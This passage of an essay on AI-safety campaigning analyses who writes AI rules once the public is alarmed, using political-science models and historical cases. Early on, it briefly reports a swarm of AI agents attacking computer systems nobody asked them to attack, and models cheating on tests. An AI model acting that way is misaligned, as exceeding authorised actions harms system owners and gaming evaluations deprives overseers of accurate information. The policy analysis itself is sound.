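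It is also unclear whether campaigners influenced the companies' change of position. Amodei gives two other reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack. A chief executive might not want to credit protesters, but both reasons are plausible even if protesters had no influence.

Seventeen days after the first essay, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page agreement with the government, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for four layers of checks on each company, including outside evaluators and independent board-level oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord is voluntary, though it mentions possible future laws or regulations (Mascellino,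 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amodei told reporters it was only a start. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

The accord looks like a settlement that gave campaigners little. All six signatories were companies, so campaigners got at most what Gamson would have counted as gains without recognition. The accord also falls far short of the pause that Sanders wants. But Trump had promised the same day not to stifle AI, and an administration with that attitude might otherwise have done nothing. The pressure continued after the accord, with the American walkout, the London marches and Amodei's outline for legislation.

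### Capture and expertise

Critics of the companies' new role accuse them of regulatory capture, or steering regulation to benefit the industry it is supposed to control. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomes Amodei's warning about a commercial race to the bottom but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Anthropic was leading the AI race at the time and preparing to go public, so a slowdown that preserved the gaps between companies would have benefited it.

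Sacks, who was arguing that slowing down would let China catch up, made a similar accusation from the opposite side. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their proposal was just another bid for regulatory capture. Amodei committed Anthropic to working with evaluators before any law required it, and that work had begun by November. This has some value, but evaluators slow a company down only if someone acts on what they find.

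A captured rule might be too weak, or it might be strict in ways that mainly hurt competitors. Requiring a permanent team of evaluators could ruin a start-up but would be a minor expense for Anthropic, whose leaked share prospectus, according to Basu, set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Drafters could avoid much of this problem by exempting smaller developers, so the exemption threshold in a company's proposal is worth checking.

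The best argument for consulting the companies is that drafters would probably write a worse rule without talking to them. Their staff know how they train their models, what went wrong in past incidents and how models cheat on tests. Amodei wants evaluators to examine the whole training process as well as the finished models. An official who had never seen that process would struggle to specify what evaluators should be allowed to inspect.

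However, companies can give evidence without writing the law. Embedded evaluators could also give officials a second source of information about what happens inside laboratories. Their access now depends on each company's consent, which a company could withdraw just when the evaluators had found something serious. That is a good reason to make access a legal requirement, as Amodei himself proposes.

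Campaigners have accepted the companies' warnings but rejected their claim to shape the rules. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, published *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) two days after Amodei's first essay. In it, the group's director, Evan Greer, called for strict regulation and said that Congress should listen to independent experts, researchers, civil society and the communities most affected, rather than simply do what the industry's leaders tell it. The group also opposed rules that would entrench the largest companies or undermine open source models, which anyone can download and modify. The statement is more specific about who should advise Congress than about what the law should require.

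The Center for AI Safety challenged Anthropic more directly on November 18, when it released a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Its organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. By November 24 the statement had more than 1,000 signatures, according to the Center's newsletter. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so the signatures are evidence of distrust in Anthropic but not of support for any particular law.

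In his November essay, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the strategy that the statement attacks. He argues that a leading company can get its competitors to adopt safer practices, and that stopping would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The Center was once on friendlier terms with Amodei, who in 2023 signed its one-sentence warning about extinction.

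## Who writes the rule once the public wants one

By November 2026, Dario Amodei had an outline for legislation, ControlAI had a bill and MIRI had a draft treaty. The organisers of the American walkout had a slogan and planned to agree on an agenda the following year. Three well-known accounts in political science address how much that difference matters, and the accounts differ on who gains when the public becomes alarmed.

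### Ready solutions, closed networks and quiet politics

John Kingdon based the first account on a 1984 study of the US federal government. Signé (2026) explains in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* that Kingdon described three "streams" that run mostly independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a situation as something the government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals and criticise each other's. The politics stream consists of elections, shifts in public mood and pressure from interest groups. A major change becomes possible when the streams meet during a brief "policy window".

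According to *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018), politicians' attention shifts quickly from issue to issue, but a workable proposal for a major change takes years or decades to develop and win acceptance. Once the window opens, Kingdon wrote, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". Successful advocates therefore prepare a solution first and wait for a problem to attach it to.

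If the public is almed but its demands are vague, Kingdon's theory predicts that legislators will pick an existing proposal that enough of them can accept. It may have been written for another purpose. A legislator with an old data privacy bill, for example, might reintroduce it as an answer to fears about AI. If nobody has a suitable proposal, probably nothing major will change. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) think most windows of opportunity for policy change close before anyone exploits them. Legislators may also adopt something too vague to carry out. Cairney's example is "prevention" policy in the UK, where politicians enthusiastically agreed to help people earlier in life instead of reacting to crises, but hardly discussed how public services would do it.

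A campaign that only warns still has a role in this theory. Signé cites Åsa Knaggård's term "problem broker" for someone who gets a condition recognised as a public problem without proposing a solution. Problem brokers can limit which solutions look relevant. If a campaign has persuaded people that the problem is extinction, it will be harder to present the old privacy bill as the solution.

The second account is Baumgartner and Jones's theory of policy monopolies, the closed networks that control most policy areas most of the time. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006), they and James True add that a monopoly depends on a simple, widely accepted image of its subject. Americans once associated civilian nuclear power with economic progress and technical expertise. When opponents got people to associate it with danger and environmental damage, the monopoly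 began to collapse. Politicians and agencies that had stayed out then felt entitled to intervene, and such newcomers may insist on rewriting the rules.

Crime policy shows how much can change without the public choosing a remedy. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, congressional hearings and the share of Americans who called crime the country's most important problem rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The Johnson administration came up with the idea of federal grants to state and local governments, while poll respondents had only named crime as the top problem.

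On this account, vague alarm can lead to a large change, but the direction of that change depends on which newcomers join the policy network. If alarm about AI brought in the labour committees of Congress, the resulting law would probably be about jobs. If it brought in nobody new, the existing network could still weaken any reform before it passed.

Culpepper (2010) argues in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". When few voters are watching, politicians leave technical subjects to committees of experts, many of whom companies employ or appoint. Culpepper calls this "quiet politics". One of his examples, described in the blog post *Quiet politics* (2011), is the British Cadbury Committee, which developed best practices for corporate governance and gave senior managers great power over the rules for their own conduct. Similarly,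 The Loop's *Why citizen groups outpace business in EU agenda-setting* reports that citizen groups have an advantage over business in setting the agenda only when they attract media attention.

Public attention may help AI campaigners less than it seems to, because voters can follow an issue without following the wording of the law. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), Culpepper describes populism as "high-volume, low-content noisy politics" and stresses that the public can attend to only a few issues at a time. A company might therefore lose the argument over whether to have an AI law but still get the definition of "frontier model" it wanted, because the definition is negotiated in a meeting no journalist attends.

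Noise can also divide companies. Culpepper cites Scott James's research on British banking after the financial crisis. Once it was clear that David Cameron's government would impose tough structural reforms, the large banks stopped working on their common interests and each focused on its own problems. An AI company that sells access to its models and one that gives them away might split in the same way over a licensing rule, making it easier for a government to resist both.

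None of the three theories predicts that a campaign without a policy proposal will write the rule. Kingdon's theory favours people who already have a proposal prepared, Baumgartner and Jones's favours newcomers with their own authority, and Culpepper's suggests that companies will do best on the details voters can't see.

### A drafter with one offer

Romer and Rosenthal (1978) modeled the drafter's power in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. They studied school boards and other public bodies that write a budget and ask voters to approve it. Voters can't change the budget, so they must either accept it or reject it and get whatever the law provides instead.

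The same reasoning works for an AI law. Suppose we score its strictness from 0, meaning no rule, to 10, meaning a moratorium on advanced AI. All numbers here and below are illustrative. Passage depends on a pivotal legislator, whose vote decides whether the bill has a majority. This legislator's ideal rule is *m*, and they like a rule less the further it is from *m* in either direction. If the bill fails, the result is 0, which is *m* points from the ideal. A rule of 2*m* is equally far away on the other side, so the legislator will accept anything from 0 to 2*m*.

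A drafter whose ideal rule is *s* makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. The strictest rule that will pass is 2*m*, so the drafter proposes *s* or 2*m*, whichever is smaller, and that becomes law.

Suppose that *m* is 1 before a campaign begins, and that public alarm raises it to 5.

| Who controls the text | Rule when *m* = 1 | Rule when *m* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A drafter who wants 2, with no amendments | 2 | 2 |
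| A drafter who wants 8, with no amendments | 2 | 8 |
| Anyone may amend | 1 | 5 |

Before the campaign, both drafters write a law at 2, the lenient one because they want it there and the strict one because they can't get anything stricter. The campaign lets the strict drafter raise the law to 8. The lenient drafter keeps it at 2, even though the pivotal legislator would now prefer a 5. The legislator still votes for the 2 because it is three points from their ideal, while no law is five points away.

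More attention also stops making the law stricter after a certain point. With the strict drafter, each one-point rise in *m* makes the law two points stricter until *m* reaches 4. With the lenient drafter, the effect stops at 1, which *m* reaches before the campaign starts.

Romer and Rosenthal's main result is that the worse the fallback is for voters, the more the drafter can extract from them. Oregon school boards needed voters' approval for any budget above a legal limit, which depended on what the district had spent in 1916. Where that figure was low, a "no" vote could leave the schools with little or no money, so the model predicts that boards in those districts could win approval for larger budgets.

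An existing AI law would change the fallback in the same way. If the current rule is a 3 and *m* is 5, the legislator accepts anything from 3 to 7. The strict drafter now gets only 7, and the lenient one can't bring the rule down to 2. A modest early law therefore protects campaigners if the later drafter is lenient, but leads to a slightly weaker law if that drafter is strict.

### Amendments and blame

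Legislators can often amend bills. In Romer and Rosenthal's one-dimensional setting, open competition between proposals leads to the rule that the voter in the middle wants most. Here that rule is *m* = 5, no matter who wrote the first draft.

A lenient drafter who expects the bill to be amended to *m* may prefer not to start. If *m* is 5, a committee chair who wants a 2 would keep the bill off the floor, because a 5 is three points from what the chair wants and no law is only two points away. If *m* were 3, the same chair would let the bill through, since the amended law would be only one point away. Greater public alarm could thus stop a bill that milder alarm would have allowed.

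Someone also has to write the amendments. Romer and Rosenthal attribute the drafter's power to "barriers to entry" in writing alternatives, and a slogan does not lower those barriers. A legislator who wants to replace a two-page company report with an independent test needs a clause that defines the test, and a campaign that hasn't drafted such a clause can't supply it.

Amendment can be a weaker protection than it seems when a bill is complicated. An AI law sets a threshold, a test, an inspector and a penalty at once, so alternative versions can't really be ranked on a single scale. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) studied a legislature where one person makes every proposal, legislators vote on the proposals one after another, and each winner becomes the new fallback. They found that if the policy has three or more dimensions and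 there are enough rounds before a deadline, the proposer almost always gets their favourite policy, even if legislators anticipate later rounds well.

Their simplest example has four policies, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, of which *z* is the current one. The person making the proposals likes *w* best, then *x*, *y* and *z*. Three legislators rank the policies as follows:

| Legislator | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
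|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *z* | *w* | *x* | *y* |
| 2 | *x* | *y* | *z* | *w* |
| 3 | *y* | *z* | *w* | *x* |

All three legislators prefer the starting policy, *z*, to *w*, but *w* wins after three rounds. The proposer first offers *y*, then *x*, then *w*. Legislator 1 ranks *y* last but votes for it, because rejecting it would leave two rounds, enough to move the policy from *z* to *y* and then to *x*. Legislators 1 and 3 both prefer *w* to *x*, so they vote yes each time.

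This result requires a single person to control all the proposals and a real deadline. Ali and colleagues cite earlier research showing that the proposer has much less power if legislators can reopen the question indefinitely. If there are rival committees or a second chamber with its own bill, no single person controls the proposals. But the example shows why a campaign shouldn't assume that a majority will correct a bad draft of a complicated law.

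If the drafter wants no rule at all, *s* is 0 and nothing happens in the basic model. But if voters are angry enough to punish inaction, the drafter has a reason to write the weakest rule that voters will accept as action, with a score of *a*. When the public has asked only for the government to "do something", *a* might be 1, the score of a law with "AI Safety" in its title that requires each company to file a short summary of its own tests. The pivotal legislator will vote for this symbolic rule because 1 is closer to 5 than 0 is.

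A more specific demand can raise *a*. If voters have learned to ask whether an outside laboratory does the testing, a law without that provision no longer counts as action, and *a* might rise to 4. The drafter then weighs writing a 4 against the punishment for doing nothing. If the punishment is 6 points, the drafter writes a 4. If it is only 3, the drafter accepts the punishment and there is no law, whereas the vaguer demand would have produced a 1. Asking for something specific therefore works best when the public cares a lot.

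Voters don't have to read a bill if someone they trust has read it. Lupia (1992) modelled referendums in which voters know less about a new proposal than about the status quo but may be able to rely on credible endorsements. A campaign with no bill of its own could guide voters by refusing to endorse a symbolic rule, but it would still need someone who can tell a real test from a short summary.

Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, admits that the model imposes "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. It assumes that the drafter knows exactly what voters want and that nobody trades votes. In practice, a strict drafter who is unsure whether *m* is 5 or 3 may write a 6 instead of an 8, because an 8 would fail if *m* is 3. The model is more useful for asking which constraint is binding than for predicting how strict a particular law will be.

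### The argument in four premises

Together, these ideas support a general argument about campaigns that raise alarm and leave the drafting to others:

1. Protest affects what governments pay attention to more than it affects what their rules say.
2. When attention arrives, people who already have a draft fill the gap.
3. Attention fades before officials have put the rule into practice.
4. The people who draft the rule want something different from what the movement wants.

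It follows that the rule will reflect the drafters' aims, within limits set by salience. The premises are not equally strong.

The first fits most American research on protest, as well as the legislative logic that support gets harder to win at each stage. But a movement can influence a law's content without writing any of it. Meyer reports Edwin Amenta's argument that unrest gives sympathetic legislators a chance to enact programmes they already favoured. In the model, this means alarm lets a drafter who wants 8 write an 8. The campaign has then changed the law's content, but only because a sympathetic drafter was in place.

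The public may also have more influence over some parts of an issue than others. Signé describes a 2024 study by Daniel Schiff, which found that social media discussion of AI's economic effects led to more attention from American policymakers, but discussion of its ethics did not. The study was not about protest or extinction, but it suggests that a campaign about several dangers may get a response on jobs and none on the danger its founders care about most.

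The second premise depends on Kingdon's claim that it is too late to start drafting once a window opens. That claim is probably too strong as a general rule. Cairney notes that governments often save time by copying another country's policy. Signé also cites work by Øvald, who revised Kingdon's theory in 2024 and argues that agenda windows produce commitments instead of finished proposals. Different people then bargain over what the commitment means. If so, a campaign that starts work on policy after politicians make a commitment may still be in time. Some windows are also predictable. Michael Howlett found that elections were the most frequent source of windows in Canada, so it is sensible for a coalition to plan to finish its agenda before one.

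These points weaken the claim that a draft must exist beforehand, but not the claim that somebody must write one. Kingdon's theory also has weaker evidence than its popularity suggests. Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, found that most studies applying it engage only superficially with broader policy theory. Researchers can easily look back at a successful law, find somebody who had the idea early, and call that person a policy entrepreneur. A fair test would also count the people who had drafts ready but never saw them adopted.

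On the third premise, Anthony Downs thought that agencies created when public attention is highest tend to outlast that attention. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), a test of Downs's theory, found that organisational activity in government peaks during the period of greatest public concern or immediately afterwards. After 1968, for example, specialists again handled crime policy, but they now had a major federal law to work with.

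The premise is therefore right about attention, but we can infer little from it about whether a rule will weaken over time. A law that creates an agency with its own budget and staff is better protected than one that relies on annual pressure from voters. Officials choose between the two when they draft the law, probably while the public is still watching. A campaign that can't influence the whole bill might do well to concentrate on that choice.

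The fourth premise is the weakest because it isn't always true. Officials may be as frightened as the marchers, and some non-profits that write AI bills share PauseAI's fear of extinction. A drafter may want a stricter rule than most of the campaign's supporters. In general, we can say only that drafters' aims may differ from the movement's, and that an organisation without a draft has less control over whether they do.

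*Advocacy Organizations in the U.S. Political Process* (Andrews and Edwards, 2004) cites Jack Walker's finding that 38 per cent of interest groups based in Washington came from the for-profit sector, while about 24 per cent were citizen groups organised around a cause. The figures are decades old, and the number of groups is a poor measure of influence, but they suggest that a legislator seeking help with a bill is more likely to find a trade association than a campaign.

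### When politicians compete to look strict

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion could fail when politicians try to outdo one another. A president and a rival senator may both want credit for protecting the public from AI. If one proposes a strict rule, the other has a reason to propose a stricter one. Neither needs a campaign to tell them what to write, and a vague demand may even push them further, because it doesn't specify how strict a rule would satisfy voters. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 is the standard example of a law that became stricter in this way.

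In the model, competition like this removes the single drafter, and the outcome then depends on what voters reward. If legislators can vote freely between the rival bills, the one closest to *m* should win, putting the law at about 5. If they are afraid of being seen to choose the weaker bill, rival drafters can keep proposing stronger ones, past 5 and even up to 10, which the pivotal legislator likes no less than having no law. Romer and Rosenthal did not know whether competition for the drafter's position would lead to the middle voter's choice or leave the drafter some power. They thought a good answer would have to account for uncertainty and repeated votes.

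Politicians trying to outbid each other can compete only on features that voters notice, such as a deadline or the size of a fine. They have little reason to compete over how the law defines a training run, although that definition may determine whether anyone is ever fined. A law that goes well beyond what voters wanted may also lose support while officials are trying to enforce it. Baumgartner and Jones, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, cite Christopher Wlezien's finding that Americans' views shift in the opposite direction when policy is too liberal or too conservative for them.

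Politicians are most likely to compete to look strict when they are rivals of similar strength who need the same worried voters, and when they can write laws without depending on the industry's experts. The second condition is harder to meet for AI than for most subjects. Few legislative staff could write a test for dangerous capabilities without help, so two competing politicians might both ask the same company for advice.

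Past cases can help separate the two explanations. If drafters decide the content, places where the public is similarly alarmed but the drafters differ should end up with different rules, and much of the text should have been written before the public became alarmed. If competition decides it, the bills should get stricter as rivals respond to each other, and the final law should include requirements that no organised group had asked for before the competition began.

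## Four campaigns that left the drafting to others

Campaigners have several times frightened the American public and then left others to write the rule. Four well-known cases concerned dirty meat, nuclear fallout, air pollution and the nuclear arms race. The results ranged from a nonbinding resolution to one of the strictest pollution laws of its time. We can compare the cases by how specific the demand was, who drafted the rule, which part of the worry it dealt with, who enforced it, and what industry or the government managed to keep.

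### Meat inspection, 1906

Upton Sinclair, a socialist writer, published *The Jungle* in February 1906. The novel follows a family of Lithuanian immigrants whom the Chicago meat industry injures, cheats and finally breaks apart, and it ends with the hero's conversion to socialism. Sinclair wanted readers to care about the workers, but a few passages about diseased and rotten meat upset them more. He later said that he had aimed at the public's heart and hit its stomach by accident. The novel warned readers about the meat but proposed no system for inspecting it.

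Albert Beveridge, a Republican senator from Indiana, supplied the proposal. His amendment to the yearly agriculture bill made federal inspection compulsory and charged the packing companies a fee for each animal slaughtered. The Senate passed it on May 25 (House Committee on Agriculture hearings, 1906). President Theodore Roosevelt supported the fee. He warned Congress that if the inspectors depended on public money, a later Congress could defeat the law by underfunding them once people had stopped paying attention.

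James Wadsworth, chairman of the House Committee on Agriculture, rewrote the amendment. His version made the government pay for inspections, dropped a requirement to print dates on cans of meat, and let packers challenge inspectors' decisions in court. In *Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to James Wolcott Wadsworth*, the president objected that every change made the bill worse and that together they would ruin it. He said he would now have to publish what the investigators Charles Neill and James Reynolds had found in the packing houses. He soon sent their report to Congress with a message in favour of Beveridge's version, according to *Practices of the Packers*, a newspaper account.

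The fight over who should pay had more than two sides. The Oregonian's *Who Shall Pay the Cost?* (1906) described legislators with stock-raising interests who wanted the packers to bear the loss when inspectors destroyed infected animals. Others were trying to shift the cost to the public, the stock raisers or both. Packers and stock raisers could easily settle their quarrel by charging the taxpayer. Within days the House committee agreed to spend two million dollars of public money, according to *The Chicago Sensation*, a Reuters report.

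On June 14 Roosevelt wrote to Wadsworth again. He had asked Reynolds and George McCabe, the Agriculture Department's solicitor, to check the new draft, and The Commoner's *Mr. Roosevelt and the Meat Inspection Bill* (1906) reported that he told Wadsworth he liked it less the more closely he looked. Two days later, in *Letter from Albert J. Beveridge to Theodore Roosevelt* (1906), Beveridge asked to see any amendment that McCabe might be drafting. By then a senator, a House committee, the president and a government lawyer were all working on the text, but nobody represented the packing-house workers.

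The Senate gave up the fee and the dates on cans, and the House gave up the packers' special right of appeal. Congress gave the inspectors three million dollars a year unless a later Congress voted to take it away. This met much of Roosevelt's objection, but taxpayers paid for it. Wadsworth could not impose his own version, as the drafter does in the model of a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, because the Senate had a rival text and the president could veto the bill.

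The law Roosevelt signed on June 30 required federal inspection of all meat sold across state lines, set sanitary standards for packing plants and let inspectors destroy contaminated products, according to the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library's *Pure Food and Drug Act*. The Agriculture Department enforced it. The law did nothing about wages, hours or injuries, the subjects of Sinclair's book.

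Roosevelt signed a second food law, the Pure Food and Drug Act, on the same day. It banned the sale of adulterated or mislabelled food and medicine. Harvey Wiley, a government chemist, had led the campaign for such a law for decades, so the alarm over meat helped a proposal that already existed, much as Kingdon's theory predicts.

Rothbard's *The Meat-Packing Myth* rejects the usual story that public anger forced an anti-business law on the big packers. Rothbard was a libertarian economist who distrusted regulation, but historians on the left have made a similar argument. The argument is that large packers wanted a government stamp to reassure foreign customers and could bear the costs of inspection more easily than small rivals. The record of June 1906 supports only part of this. The packers fought Beveridge's version hard, so he is unlikely to have written it for them, but they did end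 up with a government guarantee of their meat at public expense.

### Nuclear testing, 1963

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive ash, and one of the crew died. Scientists later found strontium-90, a radioactive product of such tests, in milk and in children's teeth. In 1957 activists founded the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, which campaigned to end testing. The chemist Linus Pauling collected the signatures of more than 9,000 scientists on a petition for an international agreement to stop all nuclear tests.

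This demand was fairly specific, because it called for a ban and said which tests the ban should cover. It left the hardest question, how to detect cheating, to governments. Instruments could detect an explosion in the air from far away, but a small underground explosion could easily look like an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviet Union would accept only three.

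In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow and finished a treaty in less than two weeks. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. The treaty did not provide for inspectors or penalties, and each government relied on its own instruments to watch the others.

| Country | Tests up to the end of 1963 | Tests from 1964 | Average per year, before and after |
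|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 350 | About 680, ending in 1992 | 18, then 24 |
| Soviet Union | About 220 | About 490, ending in 1990 | 15, then 18 |

The two countries therefore tested more often after the treaty than before it, but underground, and they continued to develop better weapons. President John F. Kennedy had promised his military chiefs a vigorous programme of underground tests to win their support for the treaty. Most of the fallout that had put strontium in milk stopped, though France and China did not sign and went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980.

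It is hard to know how much the campaigners contributed, because the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had given Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, their own strong reason to reduce tension. The campaigners probably helped make fallout a problem that an American president had to deal with. But the treaty then removed the danger that had brought in many of their supporters, which made a full ban harder to win. In 1984 the Democratic Party was still promising a temporary halt to underground tests, according to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*. Governments did not complete a treaty against all tests until 1996, and it has never come into force.

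### Clean air, 1970

About one American in ten took part in the first Earth Day, on April 22, 1970. The organisers had no common bill. People came because of oil spills, smog, pesticides or litter, and they rarely asked for anything more specific than a cleanup. Yet by the end of the year Congress had passed a law requiring carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions from new cars by 90 per cent by the 1975 model year.

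*The Making of the Clean Air Act* (Daniels, Follett and Davis, 2020) reconstructs the drafting from committee records, White House memos and interviews. President Richard Nixon cared little about the subject but worried about Edmund Muskie, the Democratic senator from Maine who chaired the Senate's subcommittee on air and water pollution and had become his most likely opponent in the 1972 election. Nixon told an aide not to try to "out-clean" Muskie, since nobody could, and looked for a position between the Senate and the more conservative House.

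In February 1970 Nixon sent Congress a 37-point environmental programme that included national air quality standards. Muskie had warned against the "straitjacket" of federal standards, but he came to support them and then went further. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader was attacking Muskie's earlier air pollution law as too weak, which gave Muskie another reason to look tough. The administration's bill aimed for the large cut in car emissions by 1980, and Muskie's subcommittee moved the date to 1975. The subcommittee also removed wording that had tied standards to what was technically feasible.

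The House had passed a bill much closer to Nixon's, so negotiators from the two chambers had to agree on one text. The White House wanted a weaker law but was afraid to say so in public. John Whitaker, Nixon's environmental adviser, warned that open opposition would make the administration look "too soft on pollution", so officials worked privately through members of the House. The House negotiators eventually offered to accept the 1975 deadline if the government could extend it without limit. Muskie insisted on a single one-year extension. When a staff member warned him that this would kill the bill, he replied that they should let it die. The House gave in, and Nixon signed the law on December 31.

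The political scientist Charles O. Jones called this way of making policy "speculative augmentation". Normally, a bill's sponsor has to build a majority, weakening the bill to win over each new group. In 1970 the majority existed before the policy did. The public had shown that it wanted something large but not what, so politicians had to guess how much would satisfy it. Each proposed more than the last to avoid falling short. *Air pollution and contemporary environmental politics* (1973), which sets out the idea, describes the result as "policy beyond capability", a law that requires more than anyone yet knows how to do. Daniels and colleagues also cite an analysis by Donald Elliott and others, who thought the law was stricter than either Nixon or Muskie would have liked. Each man was better off proposing a stricter law, whatever the other did.

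Each new bill was tougher than the one before, which fits this account well. But rivalry explains the features that voters could see, such as the 90 per cent cut and its date, better than it explains the rest. Two of the subcommittee's staff, Leon Billings and Tom Jorling, went through the text replacing "may" with "shall" so that the new Environmental Protection Agency would have no excuse for delay. Demonstrators had not marched for this change. The law also let private citizens sue polluters, or the agency itself if it failed to do its duty. Joseph Sax, a law professor, had developed the idea, and it reached the subcommittee because another senator asked Muskie, as a favour, to consider it.

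The senators worked in closed meetings, where Billings later recalled that lobbyists had no influence, though he was describing his own work and may have exaggerated. The senators also heard from the carmakers, who insisted that they could not meet the standards. During one of those meetings Jorling went to the men's room, where a General Motors engineer told him that the company could build a clean car if Congress ordered it to. Companies' internal documents also arrived anonymously in the post. Partly by luck, the subcommittee had therefore found a way around its dependence on the industry's expertise.

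The senators were also building on weaker air pollution laws that Congress had passed in 1955, 1963, 1965 and 1967. Daniels and colleagues note that the legal scholar Christopher Ahlers sees the 1970 law as the next step in this gradual development, while the traditional view is that it was a response to that year's events. Both views can be partly right. Muskie had learned what to change from fifteen years of disappointing laws, and he had the votes because of the public mood.

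The deadline slipped. Thomas Eagleton, the senator who had pushed hardest for it, had said at the time that Congress might well amend it within a few years, but that nothing would happen without a date. William Ruckelshaus, the agency's first head, refused the carmakers an extension in May 1972, but a court told him to reconsider, and he gave them another year in 1973. After the Arab oil embargo that autumn, many politicians cared more about saving fuel than cleaning the air, and further delays followed. In 1977 Congress moved the final hydrocarbon standard to 1980 models and the carbon monoxide standard to 1981, about when Nixon's administration had originally wanted the cut.

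Elsewhere the law did require more than was possible. A court made Ruckelshaus produce a plan for Los Angeles that would have taken 80 per cent of the cars off the road. The original text also benefited industry, because its emission standards for new factories and power plants did not apply to existing ones (Cry Wolf Project, *Clean Air Act of 1970*).

Even so, the law had substantial effects. Most new American cars had catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, from the 1975 model year. Andreen (2012) describes a lack of broad progress on air quality before 1970 and remarkable progress under the Act. A vague public demand had led to a strict rule, so vague demands do not always produce weak rules.

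AI campaigners may not get the same result. In White House polling from this period, only the Vietnam War and the economy worried Americans more than the environment. AI was still far down Gallup's list of national problems in September 2026, so politicians have less reason to try to outdo each other on it.

### The nuclear freeze, 1980 to 1987

Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher and doctoral student, published a four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in April 1980. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with the missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to carry them. Forsberg had worked as a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm, where she learned about the deadlock over whether to allow seven inspections or three and wondered why nobody had settled on five. She wanted a goal that was "simple,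 effective and bilateral", she told Time (*Thinking About The Unthinkable*).

The slogan stood for a detailed proposal. According to the National Academies, Forsberg's version would have ended the production of uranium and plutonium for weapons but let each country repair and replace what it already had. It exempted submarines that carried only existing missiles and offered several ways to deal with aircraft that could carry either nuclear or conventional bombs. The proposal therefore belongs on the instrument rung of the ladder, well above "Freeze AI". But the campaign never produced an authoritative text, and the many versions in circulation covered different things.

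Support for a nuclear freeze grew fast. In November 1980, voters approved it in three state senate districts in Massachusetts. On June 12, 1982, an estimated one million people marched to Central Park in New York in what was then the largest protest in American history, according to *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026). That November, the freeze was on 28 state and local ballots and won on 25.

Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a resolution in March 1982. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to "decide when and how" to achieve a freeze, which left nearly everything to negotiators. The House rejected a freeze resolution that August by 204 votes to 202 and passed one on May 4, 1983, by 278 to 149.

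By then the resolution had changed a great deal. Opponents could not stop it, so they proposed amendments. Some failed narrowly. *Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea*, a newspaper report from March, records that the House voted 215 to 209 against letting President Ronald Reagan choose between negotiating a freeze and negotiating his own proposed reductions. Other amendments passed, and the final text, as summarised in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* (1983), allowed the United States to keep modernising and deploying nuclear weapons until both countries had ratified an agreement. The freeze would also lapse if reductions did not follow within a set time. In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1983), Reagan welcomed some of the amendments, complained that the rest of the resolution contradicted itself, and refused to support it.

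The freeze resolution was non-binding (NZPA-Reuter, *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*), so it would have changed little by itself even without those amendments. The Senate voted 58 to 40 to set the freeze aside that October.

The freeze campaign lost some of its supporters in Congress when it made a more specific demand. In December 1983 it decided to press Congress to cut off money for nuclear tests and new missiles, as long as the Soviet Union stopped too. Members had been able to vote for both the general resolution and the MX, a new long-range missile, but they could not back both the new demand and the MX. The general resolution had won more votes partly because it committed members to less.

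### What moved Reagan

Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987, which eliminated a class of land-based missiles. Historians disagree about how much credit protesters deserve.

In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Wittner draws on memoirs and interviews to argue that the nuclear freeze campaigners deserve a lot of credit for Reagan's progress on arms control. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, recalled that the White House saw the campaign as a threat to its weapons programme in Congress and to Reagan's re-election. He ran an interagency group that sent officials around the country to argue against the freeze. Congress eventually paid for only 50 of the 200 MX missiles the administration wanted, and senators expected serious negotiations in return. McFarlane said getting the money required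 "an arms control policy worthy of the name".

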